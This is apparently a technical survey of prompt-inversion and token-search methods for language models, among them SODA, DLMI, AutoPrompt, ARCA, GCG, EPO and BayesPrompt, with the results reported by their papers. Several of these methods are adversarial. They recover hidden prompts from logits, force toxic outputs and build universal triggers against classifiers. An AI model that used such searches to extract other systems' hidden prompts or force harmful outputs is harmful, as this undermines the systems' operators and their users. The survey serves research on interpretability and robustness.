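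Adam bases each step on running averages of the gradient and its square. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so standard Adam corrects them, but SODA omits this correction. With SODA's usual settings and a steady gradient, the steps start at about 1.4 times their nominal size and peak at about three times. They are still about twice the nominal size at step 50, when the reset restarts the cycle. These larger steps may help the search move away from a poor choice of tokens.

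Skapars and colleagues removed these components in turn to test which mattered. The full algorithm recovered 79.5% of hidden prompts. This fell to 45.5% with Adam's correction restored, 44.2% without the resets and 20.0% without weight decay. With none of the three changes, SODA recovered 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% from a search over raw embeddings. Switching from vectors to distributions therefore helped only in combination with the changes that concentrate the distribution and keep the search moving.

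### SODA's success rates

These figures measure prompt recovery, which has a stricter criterion for success than prompt inversion but gives the search more information. Skapars and colleagues ran a hidden prompt of random tokens through a model and gave SODA the logits of every possible next token. They counted a search as successful only if SODA found the exact prompt. The following table gives the percentage of prompts recovered within 100,000 steps.

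| Model | Vocabulary | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 92.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 99.9 | 96.2 | 93.2 | 87.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 93.8 | 74.1 | 42.4 |

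GPT-2 XL was about as easy to invert as GPT-2 Small, although it has nearly 18 times as many weights. The Qwen models were harder, which Skapars and colleagues attribute to their larger vocabulary. But the larger Qwen model was clearly harder to invert than the smaller one at four and five tokens.

The 79.5% figure is for TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, with prompts of one to ten random tokens. GCG, which searches by swapping real tokens, recovered 11.8% on the same test. SODA did better on natural text, recovering 95.7% of prompts taken from children's stories and 87.6% from Reddit comments. With 100 parallel starts, it recovered some passages of up to 17 tokens. Tokens in the middle of a prompt were the hardest to recover.

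SODA depends heavily on having the logits. When Skapars and colleagues gave it 25 tokens of output text instead, its recovery rate fell from 79.5% to 3.6%. A separate test used hidden prompts of up to three tokens and only one token of output. Of the prompts SODA found that produced the right token, 98.2% differed from the original. These count as failures in prompt recovery, but for prompt inversion they are direct evidence that many prompts lead to the same next token.

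### DLMI: a temperature for each position

In February 2026, Denamganaï and Subr introduced DLMI, short for Differentiable LM Inversion, which brings back the Gumbel noise. The prompt logits start as random numbers, and each position i has its own temperature:

τ_i = ε + τ₀(1 + tanh φ_i)

Here ε is a small positive constant and τ₀ sets the overall scale. The search uses gradients to adjust both φ_i and the prompt logits. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the temperature can range from ε to about 2τ₀. One position can therefore settle on a token while another is still a broad blend of tokens. Each step averages over eight noisy draws and uses teacher forcing.

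A fixed temperature can fail, as a rough calculation shows. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at a temperature of 100, a token needs a prompt logit about 1,080 higher than each of the others to get half the weight. DLMI's nominal step size is 0.1, so 2,048 steps can open a gap of only about 400. The model would therefore receive broad blends of tokens throughout the search, and the tokens read off at the end might behave quite differently. Lowering the temperature during the search avoids this problem by reducing the gap needed.

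Denamganaï and Subr also measured the bias and variance of the gradients. A fixed temperature of 100 gave lower variance than a temperature of 1, as theory predicts, but surprisingly it also gave lower bias. This may be partly because the slopes of a softmax are proportional to 1/τ, so a temperature of 100 makes the gradients much smaller and shrinks their errors too. Smaller absolute errors do not necessarily mean that the gradient points in a better direction.

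### Testing DLMI against SODA and GBDA

Denamganaï and Subr used two open models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM3-3B. They generated 20-token targets for each model by repeatedly choosing a token ranked near k in that model's predictions, and varied the difficulty by setting k to 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21. At k = 1 the target is close to what the model would normally write, while higher values give increasingly unlikely text. There were five targets at each value of k, or 25 per model. The prompts had 10 or 80 tokens, and the searches ran for 256 or 2,048 steps.

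They judged prompts by how much of the target the model's output reproduced. They object to the recovery criterion because it counts a prompt that differs from the original prompt as a failure, even if it produces the whole target. For prompt inversion, their measure is clearly better.

With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, DLMI's results were perfect or nearly perfect on both models. SODA and GBDA struggled to get past 20% on the harder targets, and GBDA did only slightly better than REINFORCE. DLMI without teacher forcing still did much better than GBDA, so Denamganaï and Subr consider the learnable temperatures the most important component. Teacher forcing mainly reduced the number of steps needed.

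The comparison is less conclusive for SODA. Skapars and colleagues designed it to match complete sets of logits and ran it for up to 100,000 steps. Denamganaï and Subr ran it for at most 2,048 steps, although they saw no improvement after about 200. They also used the main settings that Skapars and colleagues had chosen for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, whereas the original experiments used different settings for each model. SODA might have done better with settings chosen for the SmolLM models.

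The two models differed greatly with shorter prompts. Denamganaï and Subr report that, with 10-token prompts after 2,048 steps, DLMI fully reproduced 24 of 25 targets on the 3-billion-weight model but only 2 of 25 on the smaller one. Both successes on the smaller model were at k = 1, where its outputs matched 85% of the target on average, compared with about 28% at the other levels.

With only 25 targets, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are wide, at about 80% to 99% for the larger model and 2% to 25% for the smaller one. The gap between the models is still too large to be chance, but five targets per level are too few for fine comparisons between difficulty levels. The models also come from different generations and were tested on different targets, so the gap may not be due to size alone.

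Denamganaï and Subr found the larger model easier to invert, which they had not expected. Skapars and colleagues found that larger Qwen models were harder to invert for longer prompts. The two results are compatible, because a larger model could have more prompts that lead to a given output without any particular one being easier to find.

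## Swapping one token at a time

A search over blends can end with tokens that behave differently from the blend. The third approach avoids this by scoring only sequences of real tokens. At each step, the program replaces one token in the prompt and runs the model on the new prompt. It can also ban tokens simply by removing them from the list of replacements.

Testing every possible swap is slow because there are so many. In a ten-token GPT-2 prompt, each token can be replaced by any of 50,256 others, which gives 502,560 possible swaps. Measuring the effect of one swap exactly takes a forward pass, which is one run of the model on the changed prompt. At a thousand passes a second, a single step of the search would take more than eight minutes. Gradients give a rough estimate of every swap's effect at once.

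### Estimating the gain from a swap

Hold every position except i fixed, and let F(e) be the target's log-probability when the model receives the vector e at that position. At present, e is the embedding of the current token, e_{x_i}. Near that point, F is almost a straight slope, and the gradient gives its steepness in each direction. For another token w, this means

F(e_w) ≈ F(e_{x_i}) + (e_w − e_{x_i}) · ∇_{e_i} log p(y | x)

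The dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Subtracting F(e_{x_i}) from both sides leaves the estimated gain from the swap:

gain(i, w) ≈ (e_w − e_{x_i}) · ∇_{e_i} log p(y | x)

The gradient depends on the current prompt but not on w, so the same gradient can be used for every possible replacement. One backward pass produces the gradients at all n positions. The program then multiplies the embedding table by these gradients, which gives an estimate for every token at every position.

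Many papers describe the calculation with one-hot vectors instead of embeddings. The slope for token w's entry is then e_w · ∇_{e_i} log p(y | x), which ranks the tokens in the same order. The choice of notation makes no difference to the estimate, although *GlitchMiner* (2024) treats GCG's use of one-hot gradients as a weakness.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the current token's embedding is (0, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1). There are two possible replacements.

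| Token | Embedding | Predicted gain | Gain measured by a forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.4 |
| B | (0.5, −2) | 3 | −0.2 |

The predicted gain for B is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−2) = 3. Choosing the token with the highest predicted gain would select B and lower the target's probability by about 18%. If the program instead used the estimate only to make a shortlist, then ran the model on both prompts, it would choose A and make the target about four times as probable.

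A true gain of 2x − y − 0.6x² − 0.76y² would produce these measurements. The estimate is 2x − y, which leaves out the curvature given by the squared terms. The resulting error is 0.6 for A, which is 1 away from the current token, and about 3.2 for B, which is about 2.1 away.

One remedy is to consider only tokens close to the current one, where the estimate is most accurate, as *GlitchMiner* does. However, a local search can miss a good token whose neighbours are all poor, like "for" in Bäuerle and Wexler's BERT experiment. Most prompt searches instead consider the whole vocabulary and use forward passes to make the final choice.

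### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

The estimate entered text research through attacks on classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to fool a network that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them by topic. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" made the network reclassify a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

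To make multiple changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial solutions instead of only the best one. It computes a new gradient after each change and adds up the estimated gains. Even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the network to be 90% confident in its mistake, HotFlip fooled it on more than 90% of articles. But any wrong topic counted as a success, and HotFlip chose replacements from an alphabet, which is far smaller than a vocabulary of tokens.

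HotFlip ranks changes by their estimated effects without measuring each one. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same approach to alter text so that another model learns less from it, making the swap with the highest estimated effect at each step.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short phrases that would cause errors on many inputs. They used the estimates only to shortlist tokens for each position, then measured the actual loss for each resulting phrase and kept the best few. Keeping several phrases rather than one hardly helped against classifiers but helped substantially against systems that answer questions about a passage. They also found that this method converged faster than one that moved the embeddings and projected them back to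 tokens.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, used a similar search to study what language models had learned, including which facts they could recall. Their models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in blanks. For film reviews, the input consisted of a review, a few adjustable tokens and a blank, and the search raised the probability of words that stood for the correct rating. Adapted to a single next token, AutoPrompt works as follows:

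1. Choose a position i and compute the gradient there.
2. Shortlist the k tokens with the highest e_w · ∇_{e_i} log p(y | x). The current token's term is the same for every candidate at that position, so leaving it out does not affect the ranking.
3. Run the model once for each shortlisted token and keep the best.
4. Move on to another position and repeat.

According to Shin and colleagues, making the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. In their film-review experiments, the shortlist held k = 10 or 100 tokens. They drew it up from one batch of reviews and chose the winner on another, so a token was less likely to win by suiting only a few reviews. The best tokens for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, the model classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. Shin and colleagues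 still called the method "sometimes brittle" and attributed this to its greedy search.

### ARCA: averaging gradients from several tokens

AutoPrompt computes its gradient only at the current token, so its estimates for distant tokens can be poor. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, proposed a method called ARCA, for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. ARCA puts several random tokens v₁, …, v_m at position i, computes the gradient for each, and ranks every token w by

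(1/m) Σ_j e_w · ∇_{e_{v_j}} log p(y | x with v_j at position i)

It then measures the best k candidates with forward passes, as AutoPrompt does. In the two-dimensional example, if the random tokens are A and B, their gradients are (0.8, −1) and (1.4, 2.04), which average (1.1, 0.52). The scores are then 1.1 for A, about −0.5 for B, and 0 for the current token. The order now matches the measured gains, although other random tokens could give a worse result.

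ARCA can also search for the prompt and the output together. The gradient at an output token reflects the token's effect on later tokens but not the token's own probability, so ARCA computes that probability exactly. This exact calculation does not affect the ranking when the target is fixed, as in prompt inversion.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on fixed targets, including 592 three-token toxic phrases from online comments. The prompts had two to eight tokens and could not share any tokens with the target. A search succeeded if greedy decoding produced the whole phrase. Some phrases may have no such prompt, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates using only phrases that at least one run of any method had produced. By this measure, ARCA's success rate on GPT-2 Large was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax method.

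The gap was smaller when the targets were the names of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded in 72% of runs on GPT-2 and AutoPrompt in 58%. When prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, the rates fell to 55% and 30%. Because the targets were fixed, Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's advantage on the toxic phrases to the averaged gradients. This is good evidence that a better shortlist matters even when the algorithm uses forward passes to make the final choice.

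### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, came out later in 2023. A "coordinate" here is one position in the prompt. AutoPrompt and ARCA choose a position first and then compare tokens for it, while GCG compares swaps at different positions in the same step:

1. Compute the gradient at every position with one backward pass.
2. Shortlist the k best tokens for each position.
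3. Create B new prompts. For each, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all B prompts and keep the one that makes the target most probable.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

GCG goes back to computing the gradient only at the current tokens, and it tests only a small random sample of the swaps on its shortlists. With k = 512 and a 12-token prompt, the shortlists contain 6,144 swaps, so a step that tests 32 covers about one in 190. Random sampling prevents a few misleadingly high estimates from dominating the search, but it may leave a good swap untested.

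GCG works for any objective with a gradient. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) used it to find prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model's output as a given natural prompt. *BAYESPROMPT* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) used it to search for ten-token questions that lead a small Llama model to a chosen answer. For "Sebastian Vettel", a Formula 1 champion, one prompt began "Bin whose_copy accused Plantae.VERSION" and ended in "driver". Across 371 answers, GCG's prompts tended to make the answer much more probable than the original human questions did.

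Results on prompt recovery were weaker. When Skapars and colleagues provided complete logits, ARCA recovered 10.1% of hidden prompts, slightly fewer than GCG, while PEZ recovered 14.1%. However, GCG put the right token in 29.1% of positions, compared with 17.7% for PEZ. GCG often found part of a prompt but couldn't finish it, as expected of a search that gets stuck.

With only the output text available, GCG (1.7%) and ARCA (1.6%) did slightly better than PEZ (0.9%), though all three rates are very low. Skapars and colleagues suggest that swapping methods lose information because they compute gradients only at real tokens. PEZ also does this, so its higher score with complete logits may be due more to the small changes it accumulates between swaps.

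### The cost of measuring candidates

Every candidate needs its own forward pass, and these passes take up most of the time. Thompson and colleagues used evolutionary prompt optimisation, an extension of GCG that also rewards fluency. It developed eight prompts at once and tested 32 variations of each per step, for a total of 76,800 candidates over 300 steps. A run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one graphics card, with prompts of only 12 tokens.

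In Thompson and colleagues' rough experience, lowering k, the length of the shortlist, from 512 made the search converge faster but led to much less fluent prompts. They suggest starting with a small k to find a promising region quickly, then raising it to allow further improvements.

A shortlist saves time only if the estimates are informative. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, February 2026) tested this on features inside Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. The target features came from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as text about magnets.

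They replayed GCG's best and worst runs on 50 features and tried additional swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Tokens near the top of this ranking were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than those near the bottom, though they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates helped more often. The estimate was useful for excluding poor tokens but much less useful for ordering the rest. It also undervalued some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

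### Local optima and split words

A search by single swaps can stop at a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though a much better prompt exists. Words that take up two tokens are a common cause. Suppose the target is "dog" and the vocabulary splits "dachshund" into "dachs" and "hund". The prompt currently contains "old friend" and gives the target a log-probability of −3. Changing only the first token gives "dachs friend", and changing only the second gives "old hund". Both score −5, so the search rejects them and doesn't reach "dachshund", which would score −1.

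Thompson and colleagues found this especially troublesome in searches that reward fluency, because half a word is very unlikely text. Changing two tokens at once would solve the problem, but a ten-token GPT-2 prompt has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ possible double swaps, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than three years. The gradient is little help, because its estimate for a double swap is the sum of the two single estimates, which leaves out how the tokens work together. Thompson and colleagues suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens, which would give it other routes between prompts.

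Results can vary widely between runs. In one experiment, the search ran 60 times from different random prompts, each time trying to maximize the activation of a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds strongly to phrases such as "for example". The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, even though every run included periodic restarts to escape local optima.

This variation affects what a researcher would conclude about the neuron. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but many other kinds of prompt produced activations up to about 5. A researcher who did one run and got an activation of 2.4 might see no sign of what the neuron responds to most strongly. Thompson and colleagues did only two runs for each next-token target, so other prompts may make "dog" much more probable than the ones they found.

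More runs help, but it is hard to know how many are enough. If each run has a probability q of finding a good prompt, the probability that at least one of r independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^r. With q = 0.1, it takes 22 runs to reach a 90% chance. In practice q is unknown, and similar results could mean that every run got stuck in the same way.

The starting prompt explains only part of the variation in GCG's results. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, three times from a model-generated text and three times from a string of random tokens. Runs from the same prompt typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of real text. The generated text led to a better result in 62% of comparisons. Cardoso and colleagues chose these two prompts because they had produced the best and worst average results in an earlier test, so the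 62% doesn't measure the general advantage of starting from natural text.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared starting GCG from random prompts with starting it from questions written by a reverse model, which predicts earlier tokens from later ones. Starting from the reverse model's questions made the final prompts more fluent but hardly changed the probability of the answer. At least for this task, GCG could evidently reach high-scoring prompts from either start.

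### ADAPT: combining several kinds of search

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to deal with both the noisy estimates and the local optima. It starts with a beam search instead of random tokens. The search extends many one-token prompts with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the target feature most. ADAPT can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt, and it develops three separate groups of prompts in parallel.

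The main search lasts 25 steps. At each step, ADAPT either takes replacement tokens from GCG's gradient shortlist or samples them from the model's predictions for the position being replaced, with equal probability. Sampling from the predictions needs no backward pass and can propose tokens that the gradient method ranks too low. Each group always keeps its two best prompts, and the remaining places go to the prompts that improve most. This prevents variations on one early success from crowding out other prompts.

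Cardoso and colleagues compared the methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, evolutionary prompt optimisation on 78.6%, and a beam search without gradients on 84.0%. GCG beat the beam search in early layers but did slightly worse in the last ones, which suggests that the two methods fail on different features. The comparison does not separate the effect of ADAPT's better start from that of its mixed proposals.

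Three raters, one of them an author, also judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature responds to, and they rated ADAPT's prompts significantly higher than GCG's. Among GCG's prompts, those with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. A stronger search therefore made the prompts for these features more informative, but it may not do so for next-token targets, because a feature usually responds to one pattern, while many unrelated texts can make the same token likely.

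## Making the search prefer natural text

A stronger search does not necessarily produce a more readable prompt, because an objective that measures only the target's probability ranks gibberish above a sentence if the gibberish scores even slightly higher. There is also far more gibberish than ordinary text for the search to find.

Thompson and colleagues measured how well Pythia-12B predicts 12-token passages from the Pile, its training data. The typical perplexity was about 40, which means the model was about as uncertain at each position as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. That suggests there are roughly 40¹², or 10¹⁹, typical passages of this length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁶ sequences of 12 tokens, so only about one in 10³⁷ resembles ordinary text.

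Training directly shapes the model's predictions only for inputs like those in the training data. The model also assigns probabilities after other inputs, but nothing in training keeps those probabilities reasonable, and some of these inputs will happen to make the target token almost certain. Natural prompts rarely do this, because most real text could continue in several ways.

### Likelihood and posterior

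Statisticians call p(y | x) the likelihood of the prompt x when the target y is fixed. The prior, p(x), is the probability of the prompt itself as text. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, which is the probability that x came before y, given that y occurred:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The denominator is the same for every prompt, so it does not affect which one is best. That leaves

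p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A language model can supply both factors, since p(x) is the product of the probabilities it gives the prompt's tokens in turn.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 contexts. A common phrase occurs 1,000 times and precedes the target 200 times, while a rare phrase occurs 10 times and precedes the target 9 times. A gibberish string never occurs, but the model assigns the target a probability of 0.99 after that string.

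| Context | Occurrences | Times before the target | Likelihood | Prior | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrase | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Rare phrase | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing the likelihood selects the gibberish string. Banning that string would make the search select the rare phrase, whose high likelihood is based on ten occurrences. Maximizing the posterior selects the common phrase, which has a posterior about 22 times as high as the rare one's.

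The likelihood is the number of times the target follows a context divided by the context's total occurrences, and the posterior is that same number divided by the target's total occurrences. If the target occurs 2,000 times in this corpus, the common phrase comes before 10% of those occurrences and the rare phrase before 0.45%. Maximising the likelihood therefore finds the strongest trigger for a word, while the posterior shows where the word normally appears.

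### How strong should the prior be?

The posterior can also favour prompts that have little to do with the target. If the corpus also contained a generic phrase that occurred 50,000 times and preceded the target 300 times, its likelihood would be only 0.006, but its prior times its likelihood would be 0.0003, which is higher than the common phrase's product. The likelihood cannot exceed 1, which limits how much a strong link to the target can contribute, whereas priors differ by many orders of magnitude.

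Researchers therefore often give the prior an adjustable weight λ and maximise

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

With λ = 0, this score is the likelihood, and with λ = 1, it ranks prompts in the same order as the posterior. A language model never gives a string a probability of exactly zero, so suppose it gives the gibberish 10⁻⁴⁷, equivalent to ten tokens with a probability of one in 50,000 each. Each of the four contexts then has the highest score for some range of λ.

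| Weight λ | Winning context | Probability of the target after it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Gibberish | 0.99 |
| 0.001 to 0.33 | Rare phrase | 0.90 |
| 0.33 to 0.90 | Common phrase | 0.20 |
| Above 0.90 | Generic phrase | 0.006 |

The same formula appeared earlier in research on images. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used Bayes' theorem to explain why searches for an image of a given class often end in unrecognisable patterns that the classifier labels with high confidence. Such searches give the prior no weight. A penalty on large pixel values, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, is a crude prior. Nguyen and colleagues also found that separate weights for the prior and the likelihood worked better than the equal weights that follow from the theorem.

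### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson and colleagues could not find a reliable rule for setting the weight in advance, so they designed evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) to try several at once. It maximises

f(x) + (λ/n) log p(x)

where f(x) is the quantity of interest and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. For next-token targets, f is the margin over the strongest rival. The second term is a fluency penalty, equal to −λ times the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. EPO searches by swapping tokens, as GCG does, but keeps a population of prompts:

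1. Start with eight random prompts and eight values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty, and use it to shortlist replacement tokens.
3. Make 32 variations of each prompt by swapping one token at a time, and run the model on all of them.
4. For each of the eight weights, keep the prompt that scores best with that weight. One prompt may fill several places.
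5. Every 30 steps, restart by choosing a random weight between about 0.67 and 6, keeping the best prompt for it and discarding the rest.
6. After 300 steps, return the frontier, which consists of the prompts that no other prompt beats on both margin and perplexity.

The population lets the search accept a swap that is poor at one weight but good at another. A prompt can gain margin but lose fluency at one weight, then recover some fluency after moving to another. Requiring eight different prompts in step 4, instead of allowing duplicates, gave substantially worse results. A restart temporarily destroys most of the frontier, but Thompson and colleagues found that within ten steps the new prompts were usually better at every level of fluency.

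Dividing by the prompt length n makes EPO's weights look stronger than they are. If f were the log-probability of the target, a 12-token prompt would need λ = 12 to match the posterior, slightly more than EPO's highest value. This comparison is only rough for next-token targets, because f is then a margin, not a log-probability.

### Results for "dog", "AI" and "grand"

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on three next-token targets in Pythia-12B, which also supplied the fluency scores. These are some of the prompts on the resulting frontiers:

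| Target | Margin | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| dog | 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| AI | 2.85 | 128 | understand Mori's code. It's data, everything an |
| AI | 3.77 | 1,059 | weaving Chloe Glor's code. It's data; everything an |
| grand | 3.48 | 115 | Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its |
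| grand | 4.87 | 1,481 | Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its |

The highest margin for "dog" was 4.62, from a prompt that begins "canine reading Bh triv" and has a perplexity of 18,840. Most of the gain along the frontier comes at much lower perplexity. The margin rises by 2.27 between perplexities of 91 and 208, and by only another 1.38 between 208 and 18,840.

The penalty weight determines where on this frontier a search would end. Among the prompts reported for "dog", a weight of 10 favours the one with a margin of 0.97, a weight of 1.4 favours the one with a margin of 3.24, and a weight of 0.1 favours one with a margin of 4.57 and a perplexity of 6,718.

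These perplexities are high for a modern language model, but short passages are hard to predict because their first tokens have almost no context. Pile passages of the same length have an average log-perplexity of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. On this log scale, a perplexity of 91 is within one standard deviation of the average and 208 is within two, but 18,840 is more than five standard deviations above it.

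A prompt can have a perplexity in the normal range and still not make sense. "Animaux", the French word for animals, is a strange way to begin an English sentence, but perplexity is based on an average over all 12 tokens, so one unlikely token has a limited effect. Thompson and colleagues also found that fluency scores from larger models led to more understandable prompts. Better text may therefore require a better prior as well as a higher weight.

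### Generating prompts backwards

A reverse model can produce natural prompts without searching through gibberish. It predicts each token from the tokens that follow, which is possible because the chain rule of probability works in either direction:

p(x) = Π_t p(x_t | x_{t+1}, …, x_T)

Here T is the length of the text. Given a target, the reverse model generates a prompt one token at a time, starting with the token just before the target and moving backward. Each prompt is a sample from the reverse model's estimate of p(x | y).

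In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reverse models with two billion and seven billion weights on 435 billion tokens. When they gave one a worked answer about someone who eats three eggs a day, it wrote a suitable question about a cat that loves eggs. But the reverse models learned more slowly than forward models with the same design and data, and their final predictions were worse.

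The gap between forward and backward prediction must come from backward prediction being harder to learn. By the chain rule, the total uncertainty of a text is the same in both directions, so perfect models would do equally well in both. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to earlier text being more informative about each token, on average, than later text, but that can't be the whole explanation.

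A reverse model's estimate depends on its own training text, so each prompt still needs testing on the frozen model. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues used a reverse model that efficiently found natural-language prompts for specified outputs and outperformed gradient-based methods.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, based the backward model more closely on the model under study. They had Llama-3.1 8B continue passages of web text, then trained a second copy of it on a million of these pairs to write the passage from the continuation. Like a reverse model, this copy predicts earlier text from later text, but it generates the prompt in normal reading order. Its prompts were on the right topics but did not make the target continuations very likely.

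They therefore trained it further with an objective that rewards three things: the target's log-probability, the prompt's fluency and variety among the prompts. If q(x | y) is the distribution of prompts that the trained model writes, the objective is the average of

log p(y | x) + β₂ log p(x) − β₁ log q(x | y)

over prompts drawn from q. When both weights are 1, this average equals log p(y) minus a measure of the distance between q and the true posterior. The best possible q is then the posterior itself.

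The first round of this training raised the target's average log-probability from −1.23 to −0.92, but the prompts became much less varied. Many consisted of "repeat after me" followed by the target. Such prompts are effective and reasonably fluent, so the target still has to be banned from the prompt even when the search prefers natural text. In later rounds, Li and colleagues penalised the strategies the model had already used, and the model found others, such as giving relevant facts first.

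### BayesPrompt: sampling from the posterior

Nando Tezoh and colleagues combined a reverse model with a search of the frozen model in a method called BayesPrompt. Instead of looking for the single prompt with the highest posterior, it draws prompts in proportion to their posterior probability. It does this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution by making small random changes:

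1. Have the reverse model write a question x that leads to the target answer y.
2. Propose a changed question x′. The change is a replacement of one or two tokens with probability 0.6, an insertion with probability 0.2, or a deletion with probability 0.2.
3. Draw any new token from the forward model's predictions given the words before it, or from the reverse model's predictions given the words after it.
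4. Accept x′ with the probability given below, or else keep x.
5. Repeat, and return the last question.

The acceptance probability is

min(1, [p(y | x′) p(x′) Q(x | x′)] / [p(y | x) p(x) Q(x′ | x)])

where Q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The Q terms correct for changes that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. Nobody has to calculate p(y), because it cancels.

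In the corpus example, suppose the algorithm is equally likely to propose a move in either direction between the common and the rare phrase. It always accepts a move from the rare phrase to the common one, but accepts the reverse only 4.5% of the time, since 0.000009 / 0.0002 = 0.045. In the long run, it spends about 22 times as long on the common phrase as on the rare one. Occasional moves to a worse prompt also let it escape local optima, which GCG has no way to do.

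The chains in BayesPrompt accept only about 2% of proposals, and the formula suggests why. If the forward model proposes a replacement for one token, the probability it gives the new token appears in both p(x′) and Q(x′ | x), so it cancels. Acceptance then depends on how well the new token predicts the rest of the question and the answer, and a token chosen only from the preceding words usually predicts them poorly.

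Nando Tezoh and colleagues see the low rate as a sign that the chains start from good questions, where only small, precise changes help. It could also mean that the chains barely move. Chains with forward and reverse proposals reached similar average scores, which is some evidence that they converged. But both kinds started from the reverse model's questions, so both may have stayed close to them.

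### The test on 371 answers

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested BayesPrompt on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion weights. They used 371 question-answer pairs from NQ-Open, a collection of short factual questions, after first training the model further on other questions from the same collection. They compared BayesPrompt with PEZ and two versions of GCG, one of which included the prior in its objective.

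BayesPrompt's questions were the most fluent and made the answers almost as probable as the original human questions did. Plain GCG reached higher probabilities, but its questions were far less fluent. A language model then judged which method's question would most naturally lead to each answer.

| Method | Wins for plausibility |
|---|---|
| BayesPrompt | 329 |
| PEZ | 23 |
| GCG | 13 |
| GCG with the prior | 6 |

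The gap is large, but the comparison favoured BayesPrompt, which started from the reverse model's questions while the other methods started from random tokens. When GCG with the prior also started from those questions, its fluency came much closer to BayesPrompt's, though it made the answers less probable than when it started from random tokens. Much of BayesPrompt's advantage may therefore come from its starting point. It would also be useful to compare these results with the reverse model's questions before any sampling.

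GCG's failure from random starts also shows that a better objective isn't enough. With the prior added, the objective rewarded natural text, but GCG still returned prompts such as "columbia Sour candy tattuso now". Swapping one token in a random string rarely makes it much more natural, because the neighbouring tokens are still random.

Another problem is that the judge was instructed to consider naturalness as well as relevance, which gave readable questions an advantage whatever their effect on the model. The judge also assessed how a knowledgeable assistant would respond, rather than how Llama-3.2-1B responded.

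Nando Tezoh and colleagues print examples for 13 target answers, and BayesPrompt's question produced the target for only two. For "Sebastian Vettel", the answer to a question about the youngest Formula 1 champion, BayesPrompt returned "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", and the model answered "Lewis Hamilton". For the year in which Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus, it returned a question about an episode of *Friends*, and the model answered with a date in 1998. GCG's prompts also missed most of these targets, so the failures aren't unique to sampling.

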